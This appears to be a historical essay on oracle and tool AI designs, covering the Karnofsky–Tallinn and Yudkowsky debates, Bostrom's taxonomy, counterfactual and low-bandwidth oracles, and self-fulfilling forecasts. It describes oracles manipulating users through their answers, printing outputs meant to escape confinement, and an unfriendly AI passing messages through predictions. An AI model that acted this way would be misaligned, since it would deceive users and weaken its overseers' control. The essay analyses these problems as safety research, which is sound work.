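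Karnofsky brought up oracles when he asked why such a machine could not simply report its results. Tallinn raised the possibility that the machine would seize the planet for computing hardware, the failure Bostrom had tried to block in 2005. He thought this was especially hard to rule out if the machine could rewrite its own code. Karnofsky thought the reliance on self-rewriting weakened the institute's case, because its work would then matter only if superintelligence arrived in one particular way.

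Two days later he described another way. Once people had worked out how to make computers do arithmetic, computers surpassed humans at it almost immediately, without changing their own code. If people came to understand prediction equally well, they could program that too, and the resulting system might suddenly be far better than any human at predicting consequences. Tallinn thanked him for raising a scenario that Tallinn "hadn't even considered".

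After a day's thought, Tallinn divided such oracles into three cases. In the first, the oracle cannot predict what changes to its own code would do, so it is not really more powerful than its makers. In the second, it can predict those effects, makes the changes and grows ever more powerful, the scenario that worried the institute. In the third, it could improve itself but does not, perhaps because of some protective mechanism.

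Karnofsky didn't see why it would need a protective mechanism. He pictured a program of two lines:

```
$prediction = prediction_function($data, $hypothetical_action);
print $prediction;
```

The user supplies data and describes an action, the function calculates what would follow, and the program prints the result and stops. The program has no instructions to get more data or alter itself. Karnofsky thought it would already count as a general AI if the function were as good as human judgement but ran on better hardware with more data.

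Karnofsky compared a tool AI to Google Maps, where a driver who dislikes the route can ask for a different road or correct the destination. Similarly, a user could tell a general AI that he wanted to become powerful, and it would list steps and show what each would lead to. The user could then change his request or ignore the list. Karnofsky thought that connecting Google Maps to the car, so that it did the driving, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

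### The "master" program

Tallinn thought making that connection would be trivial, because somebody could write a short "master" program that puts questions to the oracle and carries out the answers. His example was a program that repeatedly asks which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Let *f*(*d*, *a*) be the outcome the predictor predicts for action *a*, given data *d*, and let *U* be a score for outcomes. For each action on a list, the master program gets *f*(*d*, *a*) from the predictor and calculates *U*(*f*(*d*, *a*)). It then performs the action with the highest score, adds the actual outcome to its data, and starts again. In Tallinn's example, a lower oxygen level gets a higher score. Most packets would leave the air at its present 21 per cent oxygen. But if the predictor forecasts that one packet, sent to a certain laboratory, would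 eventually bring the level down to 5 per cent, the master program sends it.

The predictor is unchanged and still has no aim, but the two programs together pursue one as relentlessly as any agent. If the master program also requests improvements to the predictor's code and installs them, the pair can improve itself, which is the case Karnofsky had tried to avoid.

When Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be easy, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". He doubted that a program sending packets could achieve as much as a well-funded human with a body. But by then he had sketched a longer version of his own program. It takes the user's wish, turns it into a score, runs every possible action through the predictor and keeps the best one. Its last line reports that action, and anyone who changed the line to carry out the action instead would have most of Tallinn's master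 program. The design's safety therefore depended on nobody making that change.

Like Tyler and Kaj in 2008, Tallinn expected competition to push developers towards turning a tool into an agent. Gwern Branwen later developed this into an economic argument that tools tend to become agents. Karnofsky accepted that rival groups would feel this pressure but did not think it mattered much. He argued that whoever first switched on such a machine could ask it how to build superweapons and win, without letting it act for itself. An unscrupulous owner would have good reason to keep it as a tool, since a machine that rewrote itself might turn on him too.

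Karnofsky thought his oracle would be extremely dangerous. He worried more about a human using it to take control of the world than about anyone connecting it to a reckless master program. He wrote that it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people. Tallinn agreed about the danger of misuse, but they disagreed about whether research on Friendly AI would help. Karnofsky thought it would not, because a greedy owner would ignore it and a good one would not need it.

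Tallinn also suspected a danger inside the predictor. He called the function a rug under which Karnofsky had swept all the potential problems. As a test for any seemingly safe design, he suggested imagining that the oracle is given a very hard question, then asking what would stop it from doing something harmful to find the answer. His example was whether P = NP, an open problem about whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

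Karnofsky answered that people constantly imagine the results of actions without performing them, so a machine could do the same. His program also took its data and list of actions as fixed. Given the P = NP problem, it would presumably finish its calculation and print whatever it had found, however poor. The design is safe to the extent that prediction is a fixed calculation, but such a calculation might not solve problems that need new mathematics. Legg and Yudkowsky had reached much the same trade-off.

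Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about how people would build a general AI. Karnofsky expected that humans would have to understand intelligence and write the right algorithm themselves. A program can teach itself chess by trial and error because programmers can simulate the game completely, but nobody can simulate the whole world. He also doubted that even a brilliant machine could easily improve on the human algorithm, which evolution had refined over millions of years of real experience. Tallinn replied that evolution had worked with unsuitable materials and selected for the survival of genes rather than clear thinking, so a new kind of mind would probably find easy improvements. Karnofsky eventually gave both possibilities a substantial probability.

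Language models have since undermined Karnofsky's expectation that programmers would need to understand intelligence, because their developers write only a training procedure. Tallinn had mentioned unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data, but only as something Karnofsky's scenario seemed to exclude.

By late June, Tallinn had granted that Karnofsky's machine was possible, "just like an asteroid strike is". But he argued that to show the institute's work had little value, Karnofsky would need to be nearly certain of three things: that the first general AI would be such a machine, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another kind of AI. If these were independent and each had a probability of 80 per cent, the probability of all three would be only about 50 per cent. For all three together to reach 99 per cent, each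 would need a probability of about 99.7 per cent. Tallinn thought the probability of all three was below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent.

Karnofsky said this was close to his view but not identical. He thought specialised AI tools would most likely overtake the institute's research before anyone built a general AI. A program that could do only philosophy, but did it better than any human, might quickly solve the problems the institute was working on. If a general AI arrived too suddenly for that, he expected it to be his machine that predicts and prints.

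### Muehlhauser's taxonomy

Some of the confusion came from using one name for machines with goals and machines without them. On 9 March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, tried to separate them in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He called those with goals "True Oracular AIs" and those without "Oracular non-AIs". He argued that many of the proposals were either unsafe or, in Yudkowsky's term, FAI-complete.

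Muehlhauser expected a superintelligence with goals to have a large effect on the world even if it could only answer questions. He thought it would be safe only if its goals fully matched human ones, in which case its designers might as well build a Friendly AI.

Muehlhauser also saw problems with advisors, question-answerers and predictors. An advisor would again need complete knowledge of human values. Someone could always ask a question-answerer what people ought to do, and if it could answer, it would be an advisor. If it could not, he warned, any course of action it recommended might be unsafe, because what counts as safe depends on what people value. Even a predictor might behave as if it had goals, or influence people through the predictions it published.

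One reader did not expect disaster from a question-answering system that doesn't understand safety, because it would have no motive to deceive anyone and governments already test new drugs. He thought such a system was about as likely as a well-meaning human chemist to design a drug that passes every test and then proves catastrophic. This is a good answer for ordinary requests, but it is weaker if people ask for a drug that will pass the tests, because the system then searches for anything that passes, including compounds whose harm appears only after the trials end. Many other recommendations, such as how to run an economy, have no equivalent of a clinical trial.

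The division also depends on how AI is defined. According to LessWrong's summary, Muehlhauser assumed that true AIs are goal-oriented agents, so a system without goals could not be one, however capable it was. Karnofsky's two-line program would not be an AI by this definition, although he considered it a general AI.

The use of "oracular" in the names of two classes of AI can be dated to March 2012. Muehlhauser probably did not introduce the adjective to the subject, since it is the ordinary English word for anything like an oracle, and Dewey may already have used it in the draft behind the taxonomy.

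By then new safe designs had become a familiar type of post. At about this time, a LessWrong user called jacobt titled one of his "Yet another safe oracle AI proposal". It is hard to tell how often such proposals appeared. LessWrong's list on the subject has 82 posts, and of the 15 at the top, four date from about 2011 or 2012. Armstrong wrote two of those and Muehlhauser one, so only jacobt's might be a newcomer's. Better evidence is that LessWrong's editors agree with Armstrong that people regularly proposed the idea.

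### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky published his criticism on 11 May 2012, a year and a day after the call. He had shown a draft to Muehlhauser, who conceded that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing. Muehlhauser put the part about tools in the second group.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) imagined the institute switching on an AI that it had proved to be Friendly, after 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent, because the proof might contain a mistake or the designers might have proved the wrong thing, and they could not learn from experiments. He thought the institute was neglecting a safer option.

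He described this option by comparing two lists of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then performs that action, while a tool displays it, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, in a form people can understand. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the second step, they can build a tool instead of an agent. IBM's quiz-playing program Watson acted as an agent when it gave answers on the television show Jeopardy!, but it could just as well have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each.

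Karnofsky argued that a tool was not an oracle. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either an unfriendly AI that people hoped to control by confining it, or an AI carefully designed to want to be helpful. Google Maps is not confined and has no wishes. It may misinterpret a request and rank the wrong route first, but it has no reason to trick anyone. He complained that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed the AI would be an agent in a box. This was a fair description of Armstrong's shorter paper, but some readers objected that "oracle" had always meant a machine whose goal is to answer questions. Legg's predictor was not confined and had no goal, and Karnofsky recognised it as similar to his tool.

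Karnofsky answered the usual objections. If a tool had to improve itself to become powerful enough, programmers could let it run for a set number of rounds, then stop with a new tool. If it needed more data, it could show people what to collect and why, and they could gradually let it do more of the collecting where its suggestions had proved sound. If somebody released an agent in a race for power, that person would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. Karnofsky thought security was the way to deal with such people.

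His reply about the race explains why the institute's theory might not help, but it doesn't make the race less likely. If a rival released an agent, it would be as dangerous to careful owners of tools as to anyone else. Tools would give the owners time and good advice, but they would still need a way to stop the rival.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that summer that a tool, which he called a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", might be the best design. But he denied that this would make the institute's work useless, because building one would take almost the same skills. Leaving out self-modification would remove only one part of the job, and programmers would still have to give the machine a model of the world and find the user inside that model.

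He then went through Karnofsky's longer program, which examines every possible action. Google Maps does not examine every route, and no machine could examine every plan. With 20 steps and 100 options at each, there are 10⁴⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need over 20,000 times the age of the universe to finish. A real planner has to use shortcuts, so the plan it finds depends on those shortcuts as well as on the user's wish.

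He also did not believe in a single predictive method that programmers could copy from the brain and speed up. Mathematicians took about 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube, and they did it by inventing new methods and writing new programs. To outdo humanity at such problems, a machine would also have to do original research and write programs, even if it never changed its own code.

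Yudkowsky's best argument concerned the step in which the machine reports its result. A chess computer can display which pawn to move, but it picks the move by searching billions of positions, too many for a person to review. A machine that recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer may base the recommendation on calculations that no biologist could check. It therefore has to choose among possible explanations, and the programmers have to specify what makes an explanation good.

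One possible rule is to give whichever answer makes the user's beliefs most accurate. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the rule rewards good outcomes instead, the machine may tell a useful lie. If it rewards the user's happiness, the machine may persuade him to take drugs. Under each rule, the machine aims to change the user's mental state, and Karnofsky had wanted a tool because it would have no such aim.

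Programmers could avoid this by writing a fixed display, as Google did for its maps, so that the machine never chooses words for their effect. But users might be unable to follow a plan of superhuman complexity, and would have to either trust it or refuse it. Karnofsky's comparison therefore works best for problems like finding a route, where people can easily see whether the answer makes sense.

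Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally works by making suggestions. Computers move data around in memory without the user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People notice the programs that need their approval and overlook the rest. He added that AI programmers were generally keener on self-driving cars than on better maps, which counted against the view that nobody reasonable would be tempted to connect the map to the car.

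In the comments, Karnofsky applied the idea to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and suggested using its predictions without letting it act. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, by combining a vast number of programs, and that nobody could tell what those programs represent. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not think as he does either, and people still understand its display. Yudkowsky then mentioned the algorithm that won a million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings on Netflix. It blended 107 others, and he thought the reasons for its predictions would be much harder to work out.

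Karnofsky suspected that the winners had good ways of seeing why their program recommended what it did. He now found it plausible that general AI would need a substantially different approach from normal software, but he still wanted examples of programs whose developers had to prove them safe before running them. A reader suggested cryptography and the space shuttle's navigation code. Another pointed out that even a cryptographic scheme with a checked proof can fail, because the proof describes an ideal computer, while a real one gives off heat and radio waves that an eavesdropper can measure. Karnofsky's original post had used cryptography to make a similar point, quoting the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai, who feared that somebody would prove an AI safe and later discover that the proof, or its definition of "safe", was wrong.

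## 2014–2020: A standard category and a problem about predictions

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about tools and oracles before an audience that already followed the Singularity Institute. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced these types of AI to a far larger readership. It came out in Britain in July 2014, reached 17th place on the New York Times list of best-selling science books in August, and came out in the United States in September. Meanwhile, researchers still working on oracles turned to a narrower problem. People act on what an oracle tells them, so its predictions can change the future they describe.

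### Bostrom's chapter and its readers

In a passage later quoted in Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence*, Bostrom describes a very simple oracle that accepts only yes/no questions and prints a single bit, perhaps with a few more to show its confidence. An oracle for open questions also needs a way to rank true answers by how informative or appropriate they are.

Bostrom shared Yudkowsky's worry that a superintelligence might outgrow the categories its designers had used to state its restrictions. A rule that limits an oracle to certain "designated resources" might lose its meaning if the machine abandoned the concepts behind it, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. Bostrom wanted the machine to carry the spirit of the rule over into its new picture of the world, but this goal leaves open how designers could achieve it.

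An oracle might slant its answers to promote a hidden aim. To guard against this, he suggested building several oracles, each with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. He claimed this would help slightly, but oracles so alike might well share the same aim.

Bostrom thought genies looked more dangerous than oracles. If builders have to confine a genie so tightly that it can barely act, they might as well ask it for blueprints. He also had doubts about Karnofsky's tools. A reader in *Superintelligence 16*, an online discussion of that part of the chapter, took his argument to be that a strong enough search is more or less a goal, so a powerful tool would behave much like an agent. According to a reader's notes on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that an explicitly agent-like design could even make a system more predictable and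 transparent. Another reader had the opposite intuition about tools and was fairly sure that no agent would appear inside a modern constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. That is a fair point about existing solvers, but programmers wrote their search methods by hand, and Yudkowsky had been worried about machines that invent their own.

These discussions took place in a reading group that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, ran to accompany the American edition. The schedule in *Superintelligence reading group* has two weeks on ways of controlling an AI, followed by oracles, genies and sovereigns in week 15, shortly before Christmas 2014. Under *Superintelligence 15*, the science writer Clay Farris Naff imagined a narcissistic, aggressive man in charge of an oracle, and noted that such men are far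 from rare. He thought this was a reason to want a machine that could refuse a genocidal command, even though it would be less passive. Grace listed some possible research projects, including two questions that any scheme of stages has to answer: how likely each type is to turn into another, and which would win if people developed them side by side.

In 2015, Tim Urban published a two-part series on his blog, Wait But Why, where people who hadn't read the book could read about superintelligence. Knowledge at Wharton counted Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans, and *The Path to Superintelligent AI* (2025) still recommended the series. Its success shows that many people had become interested in superintelligence, but it isn't evidence that they had a view about oracles.

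In a copy from September 2015 or later, Wikipedia's article had a section that defined an oracle as an AI that answers questions but is "somehow prevented" from acquiring any goal that involves changing the world outside its box. This made safety part of the definition, so a system that acquired such a goal would not count as an oracle. Bostrom had treated the same danger as something builders would have to work against. The section also suggested a version of Bostrom's 2005 plan to build an oracle first and consult it about more powerful AI, but again did not predict that developers would follow this order.

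Counts of posts give a rough idea of when interest was highest. In an October 2025 copy of LessWrong's list of posts on oracle AI, eight of the top 15 date from about 2019 or 2020. But three of those eight concern a single contest, and the list of 82 posts covers only one website. It can't show how many people read the posts or whether anyone outside that community used the idea. Votes are just as hard to interpret. A story about a prediction machine has 364 points, while Grace's summary of a chapter from Bostrom's best-seller has 11.

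### Question-answering systems in 2017

By 2017 millions of people were using question-answering software, and Bostrom had already called the pocket calculator a narrow superintelligent oracle. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, considered whether researchers should study oracle safety on existing products and advised against it.

Sarma and Hay objected that the products worked in very different ways. The version of Watson that won at Jeopardy! predated the then-recent advances in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The panels of facts in search engines used newer methods, while Wolfram Alpha drew on a large collection of data that people had selected and organised. Analysing one system would therefore give little insight into the others. Sarma and Hay suspected that these systems answered questions mainly because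 consumers found that useful. They saw little reason to expect the designs to stay stable long enough to become components of a far more advanced AI.

They proposed instead to study computer algebra systems, which solve equations and calculate derivatives, as primitive oracles for mathematics. They wanted researchers to connect these systems to theorem provers, programs that check every step of a proof against fixed axioms. A flawed mathematical oracle may do little damage while people use it only for mathematics, but as part of a larger AI, it might help that AI give people answers they cannot verify.

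Sarma and Hay added that they were not arguing against oracles as a safety measure. They were right that the designs of 2017 would not last, but they underestimated question answering in ordinary language when they treated it as a consumer feature. Their paper is also evidence of how people saw such software before ChatGPT, since even two researchers who wanted to connect oracle AI with real programs did not see the question-answering systems of the day as an early stage of it.

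### A forecast that makes itself true

An oracle's forecast that a bank will fail may lead depositors to take their money out, whereas its report that a theorem has a proof does not change the theorem. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy, roughly, as a prediction that brings about its own truth. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the example of the Federal Reserve predicting a recession. Firms then build fewer factories, and a recession becomes more likely. Even an owner who understands this effect has reason to hold back, because he expects others to believe the forecast. Levmore links this reasoning to bank runs.

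Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if an oracle's published forecast of failure is below 30 per cent. If the forecast is 30 per cent or higher, depositors panic and the chance rises to 98 per cent. Forecasts of 5 and 98 per cent are both correct, because each matches the chance of failure after it is published. Such forecasts are called fixed points. Any other forecast is wrong. For example, a forecast of 20 per cent leaves the chance at 5 per cent, and a forecast of 60 per cent raises it to 98 per cent.

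Now let the oracle's score depend on its squared error, with a failure counting as 1 and survival as 0. If both the forecast and the real chance are *p*, the expected squared error is

*p* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*) × *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

For the calm forecast this is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. For the alarming one it is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. Lower is better, so an oracle that takes its own influence into account will forecast 98 per cent. It would do this because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a bank that will probably survive, and it needs no ill will towards the bank. Its record would not arouse suspicion either, because if it treated 100 banks like this, about 98 would fail, as it had forecast.

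Economists had studied public forecasts since the 1950s. They used a theorem from topology to show that a correct forecast can exist even when people react to it, as long as a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in what people do. Without that condition, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the government steps in whenever the forecast risk is 30 per cent or more, which cuts the actual risk to 5 per cent, and the risk is otherwise 98 per cent. Any figure the oracle publishes will then be wrong. The economists wanted to know whether any correct forecast exists, but people worried more that an oracle might have several to choose from and that the machine would make the choice.

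An oracle asked to choose whichever correct forecast is better for people would need to know what is good for them, just as an AI that acts would. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post from no later than January 2023, that this brings back the problem oracles were supposed to avoid.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the oracle's reason for influencing anyone. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, it maximises a reward, and at least one output it could print would let it escape and get the highest possible reward. This oracle will always print such an output. If its operators switch it off before anyone reads the answer, it gains nothing by manipulating them, but it also gains nothing by telling them the truth.

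Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, uses chance to decide whether anyone will read an answer. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everybody, which they call an erasure. An automatic program then waits for the actual outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read its answer. Because the oracle can be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, it answers as though nobody will.

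Let *F* be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and let *o* be the oracle's answer. Let *E* be an erasure, and let *I* be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*).

*S* is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to an oracle that reports the expected value of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². Its expected value is

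−Var(*F*) − (E[*F*] − *o*)²,

where Var(*F*) measures how unpredictable *F* is and E[*F*] is its expected value. An ordinary oracle can improve both terms. It can move its answer closer to the expected value, or it can use the answer to make the world more predictable, as in the bank's case. During an erasure nobody reads the answer, so the oracle cannot change the first term. It can only make the second one zero by answering E[*F* | *E*], the expected value of *F* given an erasure.

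The oracle's answer about the bank depends on what depositors do when there is no forecast. Suppose they stay calm and the risk is 5 per cent. When the answer is erased, an answer of 5 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.0475, while an answer of 98 per cent has 0.0475 + (0.98 − 0.05)², or about 0.91. The oracle therefore answers 5 per cent, people read it and stay calm, and the forecast is right. Whether erasures happen once in ten questions or once in a million does not change the oracle's answer, because the probability of an erasure multiplies the reward for every answer equally.

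But depositors may be used to regular forecasts and become nervous when one is missing. If the risk without a forecast is 40 per cent, the oracle will truthfully answer 40 per cent. When people read this, they panic and the risk rises to 98 per cent. The design removes a motive for manipulation, but an answer can still cause harm, so people have to work out whether it is safe to publish.

Armstrong and O'Rourke showed a milder version of this gap in an experiment. They trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number *i* earned 26 − *i*. If people saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 thus earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from erasures, when nobody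 saw the forecast, and its error on those fell to zero. On the forecasts people saw, the rule for profits implies that the average squared error would settle at about 19. The experiment confirms that this kind of training makes a network predict the world without its forecast. It could not test whether the design is safe, because a network with one small hidden layer has no means of manipulating anybody.

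The design also limits what people can ask. If an answer about whether a medical treatment works is erased before anyone reads it, somebody still has to test the treatment. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's score would then depend on a world in which people read the second one's answer. A regulator who loses a forecast about a bank will be tempted to do this. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would resist the temptation, and expect them to ask again in different words. Training is slow as well. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to learn from a thousand. The automatic program that awards the score also has to be immune to manipulation, which is a lot to assume when the machine it scores is arbitrarily intelligent.

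Armstrong and O'Rourke also described a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list that people have checked in advance. A yes or no is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. But people always read the answer, so a prediction can still cause itself to come true. If the oracle were asked whether the bank will fail, "yes" would prove right 98 per cent of the time and "no" 95 per cent of the time, so it would say yes. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended asking it only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

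Splitting a long answer among several such oracles can bring back the danger of escape. If people trust any message of five bits, they might ask two oracles for five bits each to choose among 1,024 possibilities. The combined answer could be dangerous even if each half is harmless. The arrangement is safe only if someone can check the first half before asking for the second.

People soon noticed that the counterfactual design hardly depended on the oracle being an agent. The researcher Paul Christiano asked whether it needed a reward, and Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replied that it would also work for a program that merely predicts how a sequence continues. Wei Dai titled a LessWrong post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In supervised learning, a program makes a guess,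 compares it with the correct answer and adjusts itself. On this view, an erasure is just an episode chosen for training, and the important thing is that nobody acts on the guess before the training happens.

A commenter on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* wondered whether the idea applies only to oracles in a box, and whether adding it to another kind of AI would make that AI any safer.

### Would a predictor learn to do this?

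Armstrong and O'Rourke had assumed a machine that maximises a reward. It was less clear whether a program trained only to predict would ever exploit its influence. Abram Demski raised this question in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a LessWrong story about a prediction machine whose forecasts might come true because people hear them.

In the debate about the story, one reader compared the danger to an assassination market, in which people bet on when somebody will die. A bettor can win by arranging the death, and wins most if nobody else expected it. A prediction machine may contain many competing strategies, and one of them could likewise gain most by helping to cause an outcome that the others gave little chance. Suppose most strategies give a bank a 5 per cent chance of failing, but the machine publishes one strategy's forecast of 98 per cent. If the bank then fails, that strategy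 has a squared error of 0.0004, while each of its rivals has one of about 0.90. The reader suggested choosing at random among the top 5 per cent of strategies, so that no strategy's forecast would be certain to be published.

John Maxwell (2019) replied to Demski within weeks, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, that he did not expect such a machine to make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Demski answered that the system Maxwell described, which breaks problems down into smaller ones, was very different from most modern machine learning. Demski had imagined something closer to gradient descent, which trains a system through many small adjustments that each reduce the error on recent examples.

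The bank example suggests that both of them were partly right. Imagine a network that publishes a forecast, sees whether the bank fails, and adjusts its next forecast slightly towards the result. If it starts at 10 per cent, almost every bank survives and its forecasts fall to about 5 per cent. If it starts at 40 per cent, almost every bank fails and its forecasts rise to about 98 per cent. It ends at whichever fixed point is on its side of the threshold and never compares the two, so this training gives it no tendency to cause panics to improve its score, though it can still cause them by accident. The next post in Maxwell's series was titled *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, which is true of this network. But if its developers train a hundred such networks and keep the one with the lowest error, they will probably keep one that forecasts 98 per cent.

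Rubi and Johannes considered the more usual case, in which developers train an oracle on historical records that its forecasts did not influence. An oracle that ignores its own influence and one that would exploit it therefore get the same score, so the training does not determine which one the developers get. Rubi and Johannes call this underspecification. They call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its answers. They think such an oracle would be ideal for safety, but they do not expect one to arise by default and know of no way to make it more likely.

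They hoped for more from myopia, meaning that the oracle tries only to get the present question right. A non-myopic oracle might give a worse answer today so that people ask easier questions tomorrow. A reader asked why they discussed non-myopic oracles at all, since he thought myopia was obviously the default. The reply was that it probably was, but that nothing in training encouraged it and nobody could yet test for it. Myopia would not save the bank in any case, because the forecast and the panic it causes both fall within a single question.

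An oracle might also learn to report the probabilities it believes, without calculating which report would score best. Rubi and Johannes give some reason to expect this, since honest reporting takes less calculation and does equally well in training. Suppose that announcing a forecast of 80 per cent would make the event 80 per cent likely, and announcing 30 per cent would make it 30 per cent likely. An oracle that maximises its expected score would pick 80, because 0.8 × 0.2 is less than 0.3 × 0.7. An honest reporter would have no preference between the two, so something else would have to determine which it gave.

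They also suspect that most self-fulfilling forecasts will look attractive to the people who hear them. If an oracle predicts that someone will do something and regret it, he will not do it, and the forecast fails. Bank panics are an exception, because each depositor is better off withdrawing his money if he expects the others to do so, even though they would all prefer the bank to survive.

The protection that Armstrong and O'Rourke designed for one oracle can fail when there are several. Suppose two companies each have a counterfactual oracle and both publish forecasts about the bank. The first oracle answers as if nobody will read its forecast, but it takes into account that people will read the other's. If the other puts the chance of failure at 98 per cent, the bank will probably fail whatever the first one forecasts, so the first also gives 98 per cent. The second oracle is in the same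 position, and neither can do better by changing its answer. They could equally well agree on 5 per cent. Bostrom's idea of comparing several oracles would not catch the problem, because the oracles agree and their forecast comes true.

Even one oracle could get into this situation. If it answers as though it did not exist, it may reason that people with such an important question would build another oracle and ask that one. Rubi and Johannes consider having it imagine a world where oracles are impossible, but nobody knows how to train for that, and answers about such a different world would be less useful. They give the example of policies for delaying advanced AI, which people would have no reason to develop in a world without AI.

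### The contest of 2019

With all these restrictions, it was not obvious what anyone could usefully ask. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to his two types of oracle. His own example was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. People could ask a low-bandwidth oracle to name one project team, pick a second team at random, fund both for a year, and reward the oracle if its choice did better.

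One entry asked the counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum over a coming period, assuming nobody saw the prediction. If the prediction was erased unread, a program would compare it with the posts people actually wrote. Otherwise, researchers could read their own future work in advance. Armstrong awarded the prizes in June 2020. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* says the best suggestions for this oracle had it report what humans would have achieved by doing the work themselves. Wei Dai won the $350 for the counterfactual oracle. He and William_S shared the other $350, Wei Dai for proposing that a low-bandwidth oracle predict crime and William_S for proposing that one criticise plans.

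Another entry had the oracle predict which action or further question a committee of humans would recommend next, and then had a machine carry out the recommendation. Its author presented this as a way to build superintelligent agents, and it resembles the "master" program that Tallinn had described to Karnofsky in 2011.

Armstrong paid $150 to a reader called cousin_it for finding a flaw in the whole approach. The oracle describes a world in which it stayed silent. If an unfriendly AI takes over that world before the forecast period ends, it can write the text that the oracle is trying to predict, and people in the real world will read its message as advice. If oracles are in constant use and their forecast periods overlap, such a message could pass from one to the next and arrive from decades ahead. The AI would have to be willing to spend effort for the sake of a world it is not in. Cousin_it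 agreed that people could break the chain by not using any oracle for *N* days after erasing an *N*-day forecast. But an AI could still take over within a single forecast period, and everyone with an oracle would have to follow the rule.

The forum entry was close to an existing proposal to train a machine to imitate people, as its writer had noticed. In July 2020 a post that linked to the contest asked what dangers would arise from "asking GPT-N to write an Alignment Forum post". GPT-N meant some future model in OpenAI's GPT series of language models. The request was nearly the same as in the contest, but it no longer needed an imaginary oracle, because companies were already training programs to continue human text.

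## 2020–2023: Language models and ChatGPT are read as oracles

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any piece of writing. It was roughly the type of passive predictor that Legg had defended in 2008, although OpenAI had not built it that way for safety. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, after OpenAI had trained its models further to reply to questions instead of just continuing them. That training made ChatGPT resemble an oracle, but it also explains some of the ways it differs from one.

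### From a text predictor to a chatbot

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers compute a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. They adjust the network slightly to reduce the penalty and repeat this over hundreds of billions of tokens. To write, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

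A network trained only to predict the next word treats a question as text to continue. After "What is the capital of Peru?" it might write "Lima" or "What is the capital of Chile?", because many quizzes list questions one after another. Users of GPT-3 therefore learned to put a question in a text where an answer would be likely to follow, such as the start of an interview with an expert.

OpenAI removed most of this difficulty in two steps. First, people wrote sample conversations with good replies, and developers trained the model to predict those as well. Then the model produced several replies to the same message, and people ranked them. Developers used the rankings to train another network, called a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. The scores are meant to satisfy

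P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, about 73 per cent of people should prefer reply A. If it scores two points more, 88 per cent should.

Developers then adjust the chatbot by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. For a reply *y*, the reward is

*r*(*y*) − β × log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)).

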